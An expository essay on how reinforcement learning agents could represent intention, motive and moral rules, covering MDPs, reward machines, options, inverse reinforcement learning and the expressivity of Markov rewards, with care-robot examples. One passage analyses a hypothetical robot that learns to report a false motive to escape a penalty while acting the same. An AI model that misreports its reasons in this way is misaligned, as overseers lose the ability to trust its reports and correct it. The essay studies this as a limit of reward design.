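# Representing the moral character of actions in reinforcement learning agents

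## What a moral judgement of an action needs, and what a reinforcement learning model contains

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the designer usually chooses the rule that produces it. When such agents act among people, people judge their behaviour as harmful or fair, honest or deceitful, and these moral judgements depend on more than the reward.

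Machine ethics, the field that tries to build agents whose behaviour is morally acceptable, has lately turned to reinforcement learning. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, complain that this work has typically drawn little on moral philosophy. They trace the trend to the simple idea that moral good and evil are further goals, which a designer can write as rewards and an agent can learn to pursue through ordinary training. They call this idea sensible but very general. People draw distinctions between acts, and how far the idea applies depends on which of these a reinforcement learning agent can represent, and how.

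### The Markov decision process

The usual model of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook. At each time step the agent is in a state s, selects an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of each next state and reward. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. The agent's trajectory is the sequence of its states and actions.

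One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. When the battery is low, the whole model comes to four lines:

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | search for cans | low | 0.7 | 2 |
| low | search for cans | high | 0.3 | −3 |
| low | wait for someone to bring a can | low | 1 | 1 |
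| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

The second line covers the case where the battery runs flat during the search and somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it. Sutton and Barto give the −3 but leave the probabilities and the can counts as letters. The values 0.7, 0.3, 2 and 1 are invented here to allow some arithmetic.

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. To compare policies, one uses the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, which adds up the rewards that follow and counts later ones for less because γ is between 0 and 1. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy.

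Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the policy is always to wait, which gives a reward of 1 per step whether the battery is high or low. The value of waiting forever is then 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. With a low battery, waiting now has the value 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Searching once and then waiting has the value 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−3) + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and recharging once and then waiting has the value 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so waiting is the best action. If the chance of finishing a search safely rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the value of searching rises to 10.5 and searching becomes the best action.

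This calculation did not use the meaning of the words "search" or "wait". Q(s, a) is the sum over all s′ and r of p(s′, r | s, a) × [r + γV(s′)], where V(s′) is the expected return from the next state onward. The action enters only through p. It is an index that selects one probability distribution from a list, so two actions that select the same distribution have the same value under every policy. For example, in one cell of Sutton and Barto's gridworld, a toy problem in which the agent moves about a grid, the actions north, south, east and west all earn 10 and lead to the same place.

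We can give the can-collecting robot another action, "take a colleague's unopened drink", with the same line as waiting (next state low, probability 1, reward 1). The model now contains a theft, with a value of 10, the same as waiting. The designer can change the reward in that line to −5, but the two actions then differ because of that number. The word "take" still has no effect on the action's value.

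The formalism allows richer content, but someone has to put it in. Sutton and Barto allow a state to be partly mental, such as being unsure where an object is, and they allow actions that control what the agent attends to. Much of morality concerns how a goal is achieved, but they advise that a reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", since an agent rewarded for taking chess pieces may take pieces and lose the game.

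### Intention, side effect and motive

People who judge an act consider what kind of act it was (a lie, a theft, a rescue) and what its consequences were. They also consider what the person intended, what the person foresaw but did not intend, what the person's motive was, and which rules were in force.

Anna mows her elderly neighbour's lawn at seven on a Sunday morning, so it will look tidy when his daughter visits. She is fond of him. She knows the engine will wake the couple across the road. A stone flies up from the blade and cracks a window, which she did not expect. The town forbids mowing before nine.

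The tidy lawn is an intended outcome, one that Anna acts to bring about. The short grass is also intended, as the means. The couple's lost sleep and the cracked window are side effects, outcomes that she causes but does not intend. She foresees the lost sleep but not the cracked window. Her fondness is the motive, the concern that makes the intended outcome attractive to her. The ban on early mowing is a norm, a rule that makes an act obligatory, forbidden or permitted under stated conditions.

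Suppose that Anna is mowing to get a place in the old man's will. She still intends to tidy the lawn, and only her motive has changed, but many people would think less of her. Or suppose that the couple kept her awake with a party and she mows to wake them. Waking them is now an outcome she intends. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that someone who does one thing to bring about another cannot keep that intention once they accept that the second thing will not happen. This gives a test for whether an outcome is intended. If the couple turned out to be away, a kindly Anna would be relieved and still mow, while an Anna who wanted to wake them would go back to bed.

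When the couple is at home, the grass, the noise and the window are the same in every version. A model that records only these features represents acts that people judge differently as the same trajectory.

Philosophers disagree about how much the difference should count. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even if causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of two bombers who kill the same number of civilians. One kills them to break the enemy's morale, while the other attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. The doctrine rules out only the first bombing in principle. The harm done by the second must still be proportionate to the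 good, and plausible versions of the doctrine also require the bomber to keep the harm as small as possible. Anscombe held a strict form of this view. In a pamphlet opposing Harry Truman's honorary degree, reprinted in part in God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention*, she called it murder to kill the innocent as a means, but denied that deaths foreseen in a careful attack on a dockyard were necessarily murder.

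Critics reply that the line is hard to draw, because some harms are so closely tied to the means that it seems arbitrary to call them unintended. The philosopher Joshua Knobe also found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. If so, calling a result intended is already partly a moral judgement, and human labels of intention may not be neutral. T. M. Scanlon goes further and argues that a bad intention does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible, though it can show what was faulty in the agent's reasoning. A designer therefore has to include intention in the agent's choice between acts if the doctrine is right, but in the assessment of the agent if Scanlon is right.

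No single weight for mental states would suit all human judges either. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that the weight people give to what was in someone's mind varies with the judgement they are making (wrongness, blame or punishment), their relationship to the person, and their culture. It also varies in law, where many crimes require a guilty mind but strict liability offences do not.

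### Acts under a description

Anna's case is further complicated because "mowing the lawn", "waking the couple" and "breaking the bylaw" all describe the same action.

Anscombe's example is a man pumping water into the cistern of a house. He knows that somebody has poisoned the source and that the people in the house are the leaders of a murderous regime. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, poisoning the household, clicking out a rhythm and casting an odd shadow on a rockery. On the usual reading of Anscombe, these are all true descriptions of one action, which is intentional under some of them and not under others. We can find out which by asking him "Why are you doing that?" under each description. If we ask why he is poisoning the household, he gives his reason, to bring better men to power. If we ask why he is clicking out a rhythm, he says "I didn't realise I was", and an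 answer of this kind shows that the act was not intentional under that description.

An agent may lack the description that makes its act wrong. For example, a man can know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally strikes a man and unintentionally strikes his father with the same blow.

Donald Davidson, whose account of action is probably the most widely held, agreed that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. In his example, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and alerts a burglar. This is a single action, and it is intentional only under the first two descriptions. Davidson also held that a person acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause the action. For example, Larry goes to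 Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one; he would also like a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but on Davidson's account Larry's reason is the pair that caused him to go. Some philosophers who reject the causal account look instead at what the person would have done in other circumstances, for instance whether Larry would have gone if there had been no soda. On both accounts, watching Larry walk to the shop is not enough to establish his reason for going, and the formal definitions of intention for artificial agents start from this difficulty.

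An MDP has a set of actions at whatever level the designer chose, and no separate place for descriptions of them. In an exercise about driving, Sutton and Barto note that the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, or choices of where to go, and they ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one level. There may well be none for prediction and control, but there is one for moral judgement, because "poisoning" is a true description of the pump handle's movement only in a model that contains the poison and the people who drink the water.

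### Three families of ethical theory

Moral philosophers disagree about which features of an act determine whether it is right. Consequentialism is the view that only an act's consequences matter. Its best-known form, classic utilitarianism, requires the act that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone. On this view, a past promise doesn't directly affect whether an act is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians hold that breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on other people.

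Deontological theories judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, and in their familiar forms they hold some choices to be wrong however good the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) stresses that these theories require each agent to obey the norm rather than maximise the number of times people obey it. This matters for reward design because such a theory forbids telling one lie to prevent two lies by others, whereas a penalty of 1 for every lie told by anyone would favour telling that lie.

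In virtue ethics, character comes first, and the question is what a person with settled good traits, such as honesty or kindness, would do and why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003), a trader who deals honestly only from fear of being caught does not act as an honest person does. An agent that tells the truth only because lying reduces its reward seems uncomfortably similar to that trader.

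Consequentialism is the moral theory closest to the MDP, where value accumulates over the states that follow an action. Other theories may be closer to the MDP than they seem, since several philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism, for instance by counting a broken promise as itself a bad consequence. Others dispute this. Whether a reward function can express the rewritten theory is a separate, mathematical question.

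### Right and good

The vocabulary of moral judgement divides in another way as well. Deontic words, such as "required", "permitted", "forbidden" and "right", give a ruling on an act. Evaluative words, such as "good", "bad" and "better", place it on a scale. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, lists five differences:

| | Required, permitted, forbidden | Good, neutral, bad |
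|---|---|---|
| Comes in degrees | no | yes |
| Has a neutral middle | no | yes |
| Contains opposites that mirror each other, as plus and minus do | no | yes |
| Contains terms that define each other through "not" | yes | no |
| Depends on the alternatives | yes | no |

The fourth row refers to pairs such as "required" and "permitted": an act is required exactly when not doing it is not permitted. On the second row, Berker imagines someone who can save a life with either of two antidotes. Giving the first is permitted and not required, but nobody would place it halfway between required and forbidden. The last row means that an act can be required in one situation and forbidden in another merely because a further option has appeared. (Knoks and Slavkovik reproduce the list with this row reversed; Berker's argument supports the version above.)

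Rewards fit the right-hand column. They come in degrees, they have a zero, and negative values mirror positive ones. The closest thing to a deontic ruling in an MDP is whether an action is selected by the optimal policy, the policy with the highest expected return. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore count an action as right in a state, relative to a moral reward function, if the optimal policy selects it there. This fits Berker's last row, since removing the best option can make the second best right without changing its reward.

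They find the reward itself harder to interpret. It could stand for a reason for or against the action, but people usually have several reasons at once, of different kinds (a promise, a harm), and these do not obviously add up. It could stand for goodness, but a single reward lets an action be good or bad in only one respect, whereas going for a run is unpleasant but healthy. A reward of −1 might represent a small rudeness, or a great kindness combined with a slightly greater betrayal.

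Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss whether a response is fitting, which in their example depends on the agent's reason for it. Giving money to Doctors Without Borders is fitting if the donor gives because people are dying, but not if the donor gives because most doctors have brown eyes. When they turn to reinforcement learning, however, they call an action fitting if it is part of the optimal policy, which seems too permissive. A policy only maps states to actions, so two donors who act alike in every state follow the same policy even if they give for different reasons.

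## Deciding what the states and actions must record

The designer's choice of states and actions limits which moral distinctions an agent can respond to, even before anyone writes a reward. In an invented case, a care robot on night duty in a hospital can either sedate a patient who is in pain and calling out, or wait. Sedating is certain to bring relief, quiet and grogginess the next morning, while waiting brings none of these.

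### Bare actions

The simplest model has one state for this scene and two actions, "sedate" and "wait", each leading to its own outcome. If the outcome states record relief, quiet and grogginess, the designer can reward or penalise each of these, which may be enough for a moral theory that considers only consequences. The model records nothing else about the act, so it represents sedating a patient who asked for it and sedating one who refused as the same action in the same state.

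The actions may also be too small to judge. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that an option in the philosopher William MacAskill's work corresponds to a possible world, a complete way for things to go. A reinforcement learning agent instead picks an action, often a tiny one, whose effects unfold over a long time and help determine which moral choices the agent will face later. For a real care robot, "sedate" might consist of several hundred motor commands, none of which is right or wrong in the way that sedating the patient is. A turn in the corridor might matter more than any of those commands if it leads to a longer route and the patient becomes too confused to consent before the robot arrives.

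### Facts in the state

A designer can restore a missing distinction by adding a fact to the state. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a robot that carries packages across a bridge. When nobody is around, the state needs to include only the robot's position, and the robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. When people are present, the robot may push someone off the bridge, or someone may fall into the water and need rescue. The state then has to include each person's status, because a reward for rescue can depend only on what the model contains. To use invented numbers, if there are 20 positions and three people, each of whom is away, on the bridge or in the water, the number of states rises from 20 to 20 × 3³ = 540.

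Past promises and consent have no effect in an MDP unless the current state records them. One true-or-false variable can record that the patient has consented, and another that the robot promised to fetch the nurse first. Each such variable can double the number of states, so ten of them can multiply it by 1,024.

The variable must also stay in the state after the agent makes the choice it bears on. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and instead saves a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise is still a reason, and it helps to explain why the rescuer feels the need to apologise. If the designer deletes the promise from the state as soon as the rescue outweighs it, the agent has no record of the reason to apologise.

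Some moral facts are amounts. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, observe that the fairness of a series of decisions often depends on their history and often has to be assessed along the way, not only at the end. If the care robot goes from bed to bed all night, whether it is fair to visit bed 3 next depends on how much time the robot has already spent with each patient.

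Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, calculate how many states are needed to remember this. Suppose each person receives between 0 and u at every step, and the state records each person's running total, rounded to intervals of width Δ. After T steps a total can be as high as Tu, so each person needs at least Tu/Δ intervals, and n people need at least (Tu/Δ)ⁿ combinations. With three patients and with u and Δ both equal to 1, a hundred steps require 100³, or a million, combinations, and a thousand steps require a billion.

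Kumar and Yeoh address this by multiplying the old total by a factor below 1 before adding each new amount. With a factor of 0.9, the total never exceeds u/(1 − 0.9) = 10u, and three patients need about a thousand combinations however long the robot works. In their experiments, an agent learned fair policies with this fading memory but failed with a complete memory as the task grew longer. They also argue for forgetting on moral grounds. If Alice is alone for ten steps and Bob then joins her, an agent with a complete memory may give Bob nearly everything until he has caught up, which could be unfair to Alice.

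Letting a record's weight fade over time seems reasonable for shares of a robot's time, but not for promises. If the weight is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, a promise keeps only 12% of its weight after 20 steps, even if nobody has released the robot from it.

### Labels on steps

A labelled MDP attaches true-or-false descriptions to states or steps, so a designer can refer to "sedated without consent" without listing every combination of variables it covers. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) treats labels as the facts that define a state, some of which may be moral reasons for the agent. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes agents that use labels to detect broken norms.

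One step can have several labels, which fits Anscombe's point that a single action has many true descriptions. In her example of the man at the pump, one step could have the labels "pumps water", "poisons the household" and "clicks out a rhythm". The labels do not record which of these descriptions his action is intentional under.

It matters whether labels describe states or steps. In the bridge example they describe states, with one label true when somebody is on the bridge and the other when somebody is drowning. "Drowning" is equally true after a push and after an accidental fall. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, compute labels from the whole step, which consists of the state s, the action a and the next state s′. This allows a label such as "pushed someone" for the step in which the robot moves into a person. The labels still add no information, since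 two steps with the same s, a and s′ always get the same labels. A label for "sedated without consent" is possible only if the state already records consent. Somebody also has to write the program that detects consent in the robot's sensor readings, which is probably the hardest part.

Toro Icarte and colleagues combine labels with memory in a "reward machine". In their example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee to an office without stepping on a decoration. The machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up the coffee. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, it earns 1 and the task ends. If it steps on a decoration, the task ends with no reward. The robot therefore earns 1 or 0 for entering the office depending on whether it has already picked up the coffee, so the reward is not Markov if the agent's state is only the robot's position.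 It is Markov if the agent's state also includes the machine's state. A reward machine for consent would need only two states, and the patient's "yes" or "no" would move it between them.

A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can sort histories into only a finite number of classes. It can record whether the robot has broken at least three promises, but over an unlimited period it cannot record whether the robot has broken more promises than it has kept. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes that reward machines also cannot represent noisy rewards, because they output exact numbers, and generalises them to allow for noise. Scores from human judges who disagree about the same act would be noisy in this way.

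### Multi-step actions

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) group small actions into longer courses of action called "options", a technical term unrelated to MacAskill's. An option has a set of states in which the agent may start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a condition for stopping. An option for sedating a patient could be available whenever the patient is in bed and the sedative is within reach. Its policy would control the arm, and it would stop when the patient has had the dose or pulls away.

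Options bring the agent's choices back to the scale at which people judge them. They can also record what the agent is in the middle of doing when the state does not. Sutton and colleagues note that an option for picking up an object and an option for putting it down may require different actions in the same intermediate state. Two robots may hold identical cups in the same position, one picking its cup up and the other putting its cup down, and only the option in progress distinguishes them.

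Planning with options tends to lose information about how the robot acted. To plan with an option, an agent uses a model that predicts where the option will end, discounted for the time it takes, and the total discounted reward along the way. Suppose two ways of moving a patient into a chair both take two steps, and γ is 0.9. A careful lift gives a reward of −1 at each step, for a total of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. A rough pull gives −1.9 at the first step and 0 at the second. Both end with the patient in the chair, so the two options have the same model, and a planner has no basis for preferring the careful lift. A label such as "rough" on the first step is also lost unless the designer copies it into the final state.

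A robot that always runs an option to its end would carry on even if the patient objected halfway through. In Sutton and colleagues' method, the agent compares the value of continuing with the value of switching at every step, and switches when that value is higher. This helps the patient only if the state records the objection and the objection affects the reward.

Options are attractive mainly because they speed up planning. In a gridworld of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues gave a planner options that lead to the doorways, and it found a complete optimal policy in two rounds. A planner using single moves extends its plan by only one cell per round. However, when they put the goal in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could never reach it. A short list of options can likewise leave out the best act. For example, a robot that can only sedate a patient or wait cannot call a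 nurse or sit with the patient.

### Actions written as text

An agent can also write its action as a sentence, as in the text games where researchers have trained agents on moral labels. "Give her the sedative she asked for" and "give her the sedative although she refused" are then different actions. The sentence can also include a purpose, such as "sedate her to ease her pain" or "sedate her so that the ward is quiet".

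Writing actions as sentences makes the set of actions enormous. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words, though most of them are nonsense. The program that carries out the sentence may also respond only to "sedate her" and ignore the rest. The stated purpose then has no effect on the patient, and the agent can learn to write whichever purpose earns more reward.

### Two robots that behave alike

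Purpose is the hardest of these distinctions to record. Suppose that sedating the patient costs 1 and that grogginess costs another 1. Robot A gains 10 from relief, while robot B gains 10 from quiet. Without discounting, their scores are:

| | Relief | Quiet | Act of sedating | Grogginess | Total for sedating | Total for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 8 | 0 |
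| Robot B | 0 | 10 | −1 | −1 | 8 | 0 |

Both robots sedate, but many people would think worse of B, which sedates a suffering patient to keep the ward quiet. Someone watching at the bedside would see no difference between the robots, although anyone with the two reward functions could calculate what each one intends.

The two robots have the same states, actions and transition probabilities. Each finds a patient in pain and calling out, and sedates the patient, who is then relieved, quiet and, by morning, groggy. Suppose a supervisor adds a moral reward M(s, a, s′) to punish B. Since s, a and s′ are the same for both robots, so is M. A penalty of 5 leaves both with a score of 3, and both still sedate. A penalty of 9 leaves both with −1, so both wait, and A's patient stays in pain too. Memory does not help, because the two histories are also identical, and any label or reward machine computed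 from them gives the same result for A as for B. No reward on these observables can therefore punish B and spare A in this scene. Knoks and Slavkovik reach a related view by sorting moral vocabulary. They find that the vocabulary of reasons does not seem to apply to a state-action pair.

Reinforcement learning has a technical notion of "intent", but it does not distinguish the two robots either. *What can I do here?* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) defines the intent of an action as the distribution of next states that the action should bring about. The action succeeds if the actual distribution is close enough to this target. Making coffee succeeds if it produces coffee, even if the agent has an upset stomach and would be better off not drinking it. Intent in this sense describes the action's intended outcome, not the agent's motive. If the target of "sedate" is a relieved, quiet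 and groggy patient, both robots achieve it exactly.

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish several reasons why it can fail. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, never changes which policies are optimal, so this ambiguity is harmless. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no observation can rule it out. The remaining ambiguity comes from the environment in which one watches the agent, and it hides the difference between A and B. A and B give the same totals, 8 and 0, for the two outcomes that can occur at this bedside, and differ only over outcomes that cannot occur there, such as relief without quiet.

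### Telling the robots apart

An experimenter can therefore look for scenes in which sedating the patient brings relief or quiet, but not both. Suppose the patient is in pain but silent. Sedating brings relief, and the ward is quiet either way. A still scores 8 for sedating, so it sedates. B gains nothing by sedating and loses 2, so it waits. If the patient is singing loudly and feels no pain, B sedates and A waits. A penalty for sedating people who are not in pain would then apply to B but not to A. It makes no difference at the original bedside, where the patient is in pain and B still sedates for quiet.

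Amin and Singh prove that this method works for any reward function that is not constant everywhere, if the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions. A small number of experiments then recovers the reward function, up to harmless changes of scale and constant. Later results need less variety, but under particular assumptions about the agent. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments with different transition probabilities or discount factors are typically enough for agents whose objective includes a bonus for varied behaviour. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires at least two experts in sufficiently different environments, and notes that one expert who adapts to a changing environment would also be enough.

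These proofs assume that the agent keeps the same reward function from one environment to the next and pursues it well. They also assume that the state distinguishes the outcomes in question. If the care robot's designer had recorded only whether the patient was "settled", the model could not represent a silent patient in pain or a singing patient who feels fine, so the experimenter could not vary pain and noise separately.

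An inspector could also tell the robots apart by looking inside them. If they run directly on the reward functions in the table, the inspector can change the 10 for quiet to 0 and recalculate. Robot A still scores 8 for sedating, and robot B drops to −2. A trained neural network rarely has a number labelled this way, so the inspector would have to find out what its internal values represent before changing any.

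The designer could also add the motive to the state, as a variable with the value "relief" or "quiet", and let the reward depend on it. This works if the variable tracks whatever actually produces the robot's choice. It fails if the robot merely reports the variable, because a report is one more action and training shapes it like any other. Suppose that the designer deducts 20 whenever a robot sedates and reports "quiet". Robot B now has these choices:

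| Robot B's choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Sedate and report "quiet" | 8 − 20 = −12 |
| Wait | 0 |
| Sedate and report "relief" | 8 |

B learns to sedate and report "relief", as A does. The robots are indistinguishable again, and both are now recorded as acting to relieve pain.

A more careful designer could make the robot choose a goal first and then hand control to an option that pursues only that goal. The variable would then affect what the arm does, since an option aimed at relief would stop when the pain stops, even if the patient was still making a noise. Sutton and colleagues describe options with subgoals, but they assume that the subgoals are given and do not ask where they come from, which is the question that matters for the two robots. B can select the goal "relief" because relieving a patient who is crying out also makes the ward quiet. B then intends relief, but as a means to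 quiet. The variable correctly records that B selected relief, but not that B selected it for the sake of quiet.

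## Checking whether a reward function can express the moral verdict

Even if the state contains every fact that bears on the moral verdict, the designer still has to express that verdict as a number for each step, and some verdicts cannot be expressed this way.

Reinforcement learning researchers usually work as if a suitable reward function always exists. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives over time, called the reward. If this includes moral purposes, making an agent moral means finding the right rewards.

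### Sets of acceptable policies

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines the hypothesis using two characters. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob learns only from the rewards she gives him. Alice may think of the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. A set of acceptable policies suits morality well, since morality usually permits several ways of acting and rules out the rest.

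A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all tie for the highest value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues consider only Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on earlier history. They prove that each of the three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward expresses. One example requires a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

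A moral example has the same structure. The care robot visits two patients, one after the other. They have the same pain and ask for the same sedative. The ward's rule is to treat them alike, so the robot may give the sedative to both or withhold it from both. Let the reward at the first bed be a for giving and b for withholding, and at the second bed c for giving and d for withholding. With a discount of 0.9, the four policies have these values:

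| First patient | Second patient | Value |
|---|---|---|
| give | give | a + 0.9c |
| withhold | withhold | b + 0.9d |
| give | withhold | a + 0.9d |
| withhold | give | b + 0.9c |

The first two values add up to a + b + 0.9(c + d), and so do the last two. Both equal treatments therefore can't be better than both unequal ones, because then the first sum would be larger. For example, if giving to both is worth 5 and withholding from both is worth 3, the values of the two unequal treatments also add up to 8. At least one of them is then worth 4 or more, so the robot would choose it over withholding from both. If the two equal treatments tie for best, all four policies tie.

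Abel and colleagues give the proof for the case in which the agent must choose a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the two actions at one bed turns this into the case in which the agent must choose the same action in both states.

The designer can avoid the problem by choosing one of the two equal treatments. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that for any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some reward function makes that policy optimal. "Give to both" is therefore easy to reward. But under the ward's rule, giving to both and withholding from both are equally good, while this reward function scores giving higher.

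Another failure involves states that the agent never reaches. Suppose two robots behave identically on their own ward, but one of them would sedate patients against their will on a ward it never visits. People who knew this would think worse of that robot. The two robots' policies have the same value from the starting state under every reward function, because the unvisited ward adds nothing to either.

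### Searching for a reward

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It works because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards. Each weight is the expected number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits discounted. For example, the policy "give to both" has a weight of 1 for giving at the first bed and a discounted weight of 0.9 for giving at the second.

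Alice lists the acceptable policies. The method then finds their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. It sets up a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to search for rewards that make the acceptable policies tie and beat every neighbour by as large a margin as possible. Beating the neighbours is enough to beat every unacceptable policy, because any unacceptable policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and it must pass through a neighbour on the way.

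In the two-patient example, the neighbours of the equal treatments are the two unequal ones. The sums above mean the margin must be zero, so the method finds that no reward function can express the verdict.

The method is fast relative to the length of Alice's list, but the problem becomes computationally hard if the rewards may take only a few values, such as 0 and 1. For moral purposes, the obstacle is the length of the list. With 20 states and two actions there are 2²⁰ policies, about a million, and a moral rule might permit half of them. The answer also holds only for the environments Alice has specified. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

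Failures are common even in tiny environments. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, no reward function could express some of the sets. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, so rules like the ward's, which permit opposite courses of action, are less likely to be expressible.

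### Adding memory

The two-patient rule fails because the reward at the second bed can't depend on what happened at the first. A reward machine, the small memory device from the coffee-delivery example, removes this restriction. In the version that *RM-VLM* (2026) defines, the machine gives rewards for moves between its states, and the agent chooses its action based on both the environment's state and the machine's.

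For the ward, the machine moves to "gave" or "withheld" after the first bed. After the second bed it moves to "alike" or "unlike", and a move to "alike" gives a reward of 1. Both equal treatments now have a value of 0.9, and both unequal ones have a value of 0. The earlier proof no longer applies because the reward for giving at the second bed depends on whether the agent gave at the first, so the terms do not cancel.

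The extra memory multiplies the number of states the agent must learn about, but the agent can partly make up for this by learning more from each step. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes a method that uses each step to update the agent's values for every state of the machine. When the robot gives the sedative at the second bed, it learns what reward this would have brought both after giving the sedative at the first bed and after withholding it there.

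Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of writing an objective. Reward machines can express every ranking of policies that Markov rewards can, and more, but several other formalisms can express rankings that reward machines cannot. None of the 17 is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that reward machines cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence of behaviour, such as returning to every patient infinitely often.

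### Five conditions on the designer's preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) consider a designer's preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that produce one history or another by chance. They prove that a Markov reward matching these preferences exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Their theorem, which they have also formalised in the proof language Lean, allows the discount to vary from step to step. The first four conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern.

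Completeness requires the designer to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them, so having no view violates it. Some philosophers think that values such as justice and mercy cannot be compared, and a designer who agrees may have no view about many pairs of lotteries. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that completeness also fails for living things because there is no ranking of grass against grasshoppers. But the lack of a ranking between species doesn't show that any one animal has incomplete preferences.

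Transitivity requires that a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. One person's preferences usually meet this condition, but a group's may not. In an example from *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), two-thirds of judgements favour response A over B, two-thirds favour B over C, and two-thirds favour C over A. Three people produce this pattern if they rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. No reward function fits these majorities, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. A designer who pools moral judgements from many people can therefore violate transitivity even when each person's judgements are consistent.

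Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. A limit on expected harm can violate this condition. Suppose a hospital ward allows at most a 10% chance of harm. Drug A brings 10 units of relief with a 20% chance of harm, and drug B brings 4 units with none. The ward prefers B because A exceeds the limit. If the patient instead gets a drug only when a coin lands heads, choosing A gives an expected relief of 5 and a 10% chance of harm, which is within the limit. Choosing B gives an expected relief of only 2, so the ward now prefers A.

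Bowling and colleagues give a similar example, and Hamidi and Deacon add that the best policy under such a limit may have to be random. The ward does best by tossing a coin between the two drugs, for an expected relief of 7 and a 10% chance of harm. No reward function makes the coin toss strictly best, because its value is the average of the two drugs' values. It is debatable whether the coin toss is morally best. A patient assigned drug A by the coin toss still faces a 20% chance of harm, which seems a reason to doubt the limit rather than the axiom.

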